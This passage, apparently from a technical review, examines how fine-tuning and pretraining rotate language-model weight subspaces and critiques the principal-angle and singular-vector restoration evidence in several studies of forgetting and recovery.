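where C is the covariance of the inputs, the vⱼ are its principal directions and the λⱼ are the variances along them. Each part of the update therefore counts in proportion to the input variance along the direction it reads.

If the update rotates a₁ by a small angle θ towards a perpendicular direction c, then E is approximately θσ₁cb₁ᵀ, and the average squared change in the outputs is θ²σ₁² times the input variance along c. If b₁ rotates instead, the change is θ²σ₁² times the input variance along a₁. Principal angles do not account for the singular value or the input variance.

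For example, suppose one output neuron receives input from two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 100 and 1. W then has a single column, so its input-side subspace is a line. The table shows the effect of rotating that line by 10°.

| Weight vector before | Weight vector after | Weight overlap | Squared output change, relative to original variance | Angle between old and new response patterns |
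|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), reads the strong neuron | (0.98, 0.17) | 0.97 | 0.05% | 1° |
| (0, 1), reads the weak neuron | (0.17, 0.98) | 0.97 | 302% | 60° |

The weights rotate by the same amount in both cases. In the second case, the rotated weights pick up a small fraction of a much stronger signal, which dominates the output.

A layer's outputs can also change when its weights W do not, because earlier layers can change its inputs X. If the inputs change by ΔX and the weights by E, the outputs change by ΔX·W + XE + ΔX·E. Only the last two terms depend on the layer's own update.

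Rotations in successive layers can also cancel. If a network applies W₁ and then W₂ with no nonlinearity between them, replacing them with W₁R and RᵀW₂ leaves the product unchanged for any rotation R. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, use this fact to argue that fine-tuning tends to rotate singular vectors because changing singular values alters the weights more. They calculate that a rotation of size η adds a squared weight change of order η², while a change of size η in the singular values adds one of order η. The second figure should also be of order η², so the argument does not show that fine-tuning favors rotation.

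### Forgetting and recovery in two language models

That study and its follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), link rotation to the loss of out-of-distribution ability, or performance on problems that differ systematically from the training problems. Both studies trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of imitating examples.

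In the main task, the model receives four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. The table shows the first study's accuracy results on that test.

| Model | Best supervised checkpoint | End of supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
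|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

The test has 234 problems, so Llama lost 20 correct answers during supervised fine-tuning and Qwen lost 6. Qwen's loss could easily be chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the first column. This weakens the conclusion that reinforcement learning restores ability but rarely exceeds the earlier peak.

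The follow-up found a similar pattern in two other tasks. In one, models learned to navigate with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". In the other, they learned to compute the rank of a matrix and then had to compute determinants. Jin and colleagues provide broader evidence from Qwen-2.5-7B, which they trained on general mathematics and reasoning data. Its average score on six benchmarks of other abilities fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during supervised fine-tuning and recovered to 54.6 after reinforcement learning.

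### Restoring directions or strengths

To find out which part of the weight change mattered, the follow-up combined the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices from one checkpoint with the singular values from another. Restoring the final supervised model's singular values to those of its best out-of-distribution checkpoint had a negligible effect, while restoring its singular vectors had much larger effects. In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered out-of-distribution accuracy, but restoring them in the first 30 layers greatly reduced accuracy on the trained task. Qwen's out-of-distribution accuracy changed little.

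Jin and colleagues conclude that rotation matters more than the singular values, but their two interventions differ greatly in size. In the matrices they plot, no singular value changed by more than about 0.005, so restoring the singular values barely alters the matrix, while restoring all the singular vectors almost recreates the earlier matrix. The result mostly confirms that a model behaves as it did before when its earlier weights are restored. A fairer test would compare changes to the singular vectors with changes to the singular values that alter the weights by the same amount.

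Nearly constant singular values are not a distinctive feature of fine-tuning, because even random noise would mostly rotate the singular vectors. To first order, an update E changes the i-th singular value by aᵢᵀEbᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the corresponding left and right singular vectors. A 4,096 × 1,024 matrix has 1,024 singular values but about 4.2 million entries. If E is random, on average only 1/4,096 of its squared Frobenius norm goes into changing the singular values, and the rest rotates the singular vectors.

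Partial restorations are more informative because they can show which directions matter. In the first study, restoring the directions with the largest 20% of singular values recovered 70–80% of out-of-distribution performance. But a partial restoration can damage the matrix. Suppose directions a and b have nearly equal singular values and swap order during training, from (a, b) to (b, a). Restoring only the first position gives (a, a), which duplicates a and deletes b.

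The first study also ran the test in reverse by giving the model trained with reinforcement learning the singular vectors from the end of supervised fine-tuning. Llama's accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%. This intervention also nearly recreates the older matrices.

The follow-up then tried to prevent the rotation by removing, during supervised fine-tuning, the part of each gradient that reads from or writes to a matrix's leading singular directions. With this protection, out-of-distribution accuracy was higher at 9 of 12 checkpoints (7.7% versus 4.7% at the last), while accuracy on the trained task was about the same. Protecting an equal number of random directions would show whether the benefit depends on protecting the leading ones or whether any restriction on the update helps.

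### When every singular vector is kept

Both studies also measured principal angles between the original and fine-tuned matrices, using all the singular vectors. The follow-up's example is the key projection in Llama's first layer, where the angles rose smoothly from around 25–30° to 90°. The curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlapped.

Keeping every vector makes the comparison uninformative on at least one side, as with full-rank activations. The key projection maps 4,096 inputs to 1,024 outputs, so if it has full rank, its output-side vectors span the whole output space and every angle there is zero. For a full-rank square matrix, every angle is zero on both sides. The published curve must therefore come from the input side, where the vectors span 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions.

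Angles on the input side can be nonzero, but unrelated subspaces would produce almost the same curve. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a large d-dimensional space, the largest squared cosine is about

4(k/d)(1 − k/d).

For unrelated subspaces with k/d = 1/4, the squared cosine of the smallest angle is 0.75, so that angle is 30°, and the other angles rise almost linearly to 90°. The first study plotted an MLP matrix that maps 4,096 inputs to 14,336 outputs. Its input-side subspace is the whole input space, while unrelated subspaces on the output side would have a smallest angle of about 25°.

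Fine-tuning probably did not randomize the subspaces this thoroughly. The vector (W + E)b₁ = σ₁a₁ + Eb₁ lies in the new input-side subspace, and the sine of its angle to a₁ is at most ‖E‖/σ₁. If the smallest principal angle is 25°, the norm of the update, ‖E‖, must therefore be at least 42% of the matrix's largest singular value, σ₁. A mistake such as comparing mismatched matrices could also explain the curves, including why the two training methods appear to produce the same rotation.

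The follow-up's measurements at lower ranks support this suspicion. The table gives the rotation of the input-side subspace relative to the original model, though the paper does not specify which matrix was measured or whether the values are average or largest angles.

| Rank kept | Supervised fine-tuning | With leading directions protected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00° | 0.00° |
| 32 | 0.69° | 0.00° |
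| 128 | 0.75° | 0.00° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 0.70° |
| 512 | 13.9° | 11.8° |

If the leading 384 directions of a matrix are within 1° of their old subspace, the smallest angle between the full subspaces must also be below 1°, because adding directions never increases the smallest angle. The table and the 25–30° curve therefore cannot both be right if they describe the same matrix. The jump at rank 512 could come from nearly equal singular values around the cut-off.

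The first study also misreads the order of the angles. Principal angles are sorted from smallest to largest, so the curve would rise whichever singular vectors had moved. The study takes the small angles at the start of the curve as evidence that the leading singular vectors are preserved, and the large angles at the end as evidence that the weaker ones change.

### Stable subspaces in CERSA

In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) found almost no rotation in the leading weight subspaces of ViT-Large, a vision transformer. They fine-tuned the full model separately on each of eight image datasets and compared the query, key and value matrices with the originals. For each matrix, they kept the leading singular directions that accounted for 95% of the sum of squared singular values. The original and fine-tuned subspaces overlapped by 99.55–99.96% on both the input and output sides. Keeping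 90–95% of this sum typically takes 10–50% of the dimensions, so unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 10–50%.

This result agrees with the angles below 1° that the follow-up reported at ranks up to 384. It conflicts only with the full-rank curves, which are doubtful and include the weak directions that CERSA leaves out. The models and tasks differ, so CERSA does not show that the language models' subspaces were equally stable.

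A matrix can also change considerably while overlap stays high, because its singular vectors can rotate within a fixed subspace. If W = 10a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ becomes 10a₂b₁ᵀ + a₁b₂ᵀ, the overlap at k = 2 is 1 for both the left and right singular subspaces, although the largest singular value now pairs b₁ with a₂ instead of a₁.

The paper's fine-tuning method, CERSA, relies on this freedom. It freezes the leading singular vectors U and V and trains a small matrix S between them, so the new weights are USVᵀ. The leading subspaces stay fixed, but S can change the singular values and rotate the singular vectors within those subspaces. CERSA averaged 90.6% accuracy on the eight datasets, compared with 90.2% for full fine-tuning.

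Restricting S to its diagonal allows only the singular values to change. With this restriction, average accuracy on three of the datasets fell only from 90.7% to 90.0%. A model can therefore adapt largely through changes to its singular values, even if unrestricted training barely changes them.

Stable subspaces did not prevent forgetting. Full fine-tuning on one of four datasets lowered accuracy on the other three by an average of 17.8% relative to the original model, even though the overlaps for all four were above 99.5%. With CERSA, accuracy on the other datasets rose by 1.5%. The subspaces may not explain this difference, because full fine-tuning changed every weight, while CERSA changed only the query, key and value matrices and the classifier.

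### Where updates fall relative to the inputs

The formula for output change is a reason to compare the weight update with the subspace of the layer's inputs, rather than the old weights with the new ones. Ruscio and Thompson did this for 14 pairs of language models before and after alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. For the query and key matrices, they measured the share of the update's squared size that lies in the 50 leading input directions and divided it by the chance value, k/d.

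The average ratio was 2.08, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, only about 2.5% of the update lies in the leading input subspace. If that subspace holds half of the input variance, and the update is spread evenly within it and within the remaining directions, it still accounts for about two thirds of the output change. Angles between old and new weights would not reveal this disproportionate effect.

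The low share is partly due to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradient for supervised fine-tuning had a ratio of 7.6. The Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight, reduced it to 3.1. Continued pretraining and preference training also produced updates concentrated in the leading input directions, so this concentration is not specific to alignment training.

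### The unembedding during pretraining

Pretraining rotates some weights much more than fine-tuning does. The clearest example is the unembedding, the matrix that converts a language model's last activation vector into a score for every token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading subspaces of this matrix between successive checkpoints of three Pythia models, using a distance equivalent to √(1 − overlap).

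Over 143,000 training steps, the ten leading directions moved most between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller models, and between steps 256 and 512 in the largest. Later checkpoints are up to 14,000 steps apart, so longer gaps between checkpoints do not explain this early movement.

Ruscio and Thompson found a similar early change in Pythia-410M. The overlap between the unembedding's 50 leading directions and their starting subspace fell to 0.149 by step 1,000 and was 0.135 at the end of training, compared with 0.049 expected by chance. However, a subspace can keep rotating while its overlap with the starting subspace stays nearly constant. Comparing successive checkpoints can detect this rotation.

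Some changes to the unembedding have no effect on predictions. Adding the same vector to every token's row shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. He et al. found that this shared vector dominates the leading singular direction after early training, and they subtract it before measuring angles. Rescaling the coordinates of the last activation vector and compensating in the unembedding changes the directions of the unembedding's rows but not the scores, and their method does not correct for this.

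Holding the activations fixed and swapping in an unembedding from another checkpoint tests whether a change in the unembedding affects predictions. Replacing Pythia-1B's unembedding at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 reduced the prediction loss by 1.50 nats per token. The activations at step 256 therefore already contained information that the model's own unembedding could not yet use.

In another swap, applying the final unembedding to activations from step 1,000 raised accuracy on choosing between singular and plural verbs from 80.0% to 92.5%. When the researchers first rotated the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 unembedding as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The rotation preserved the angles between the tokens' rows, so the drop came from changing the rows' orientation relative to the activations.
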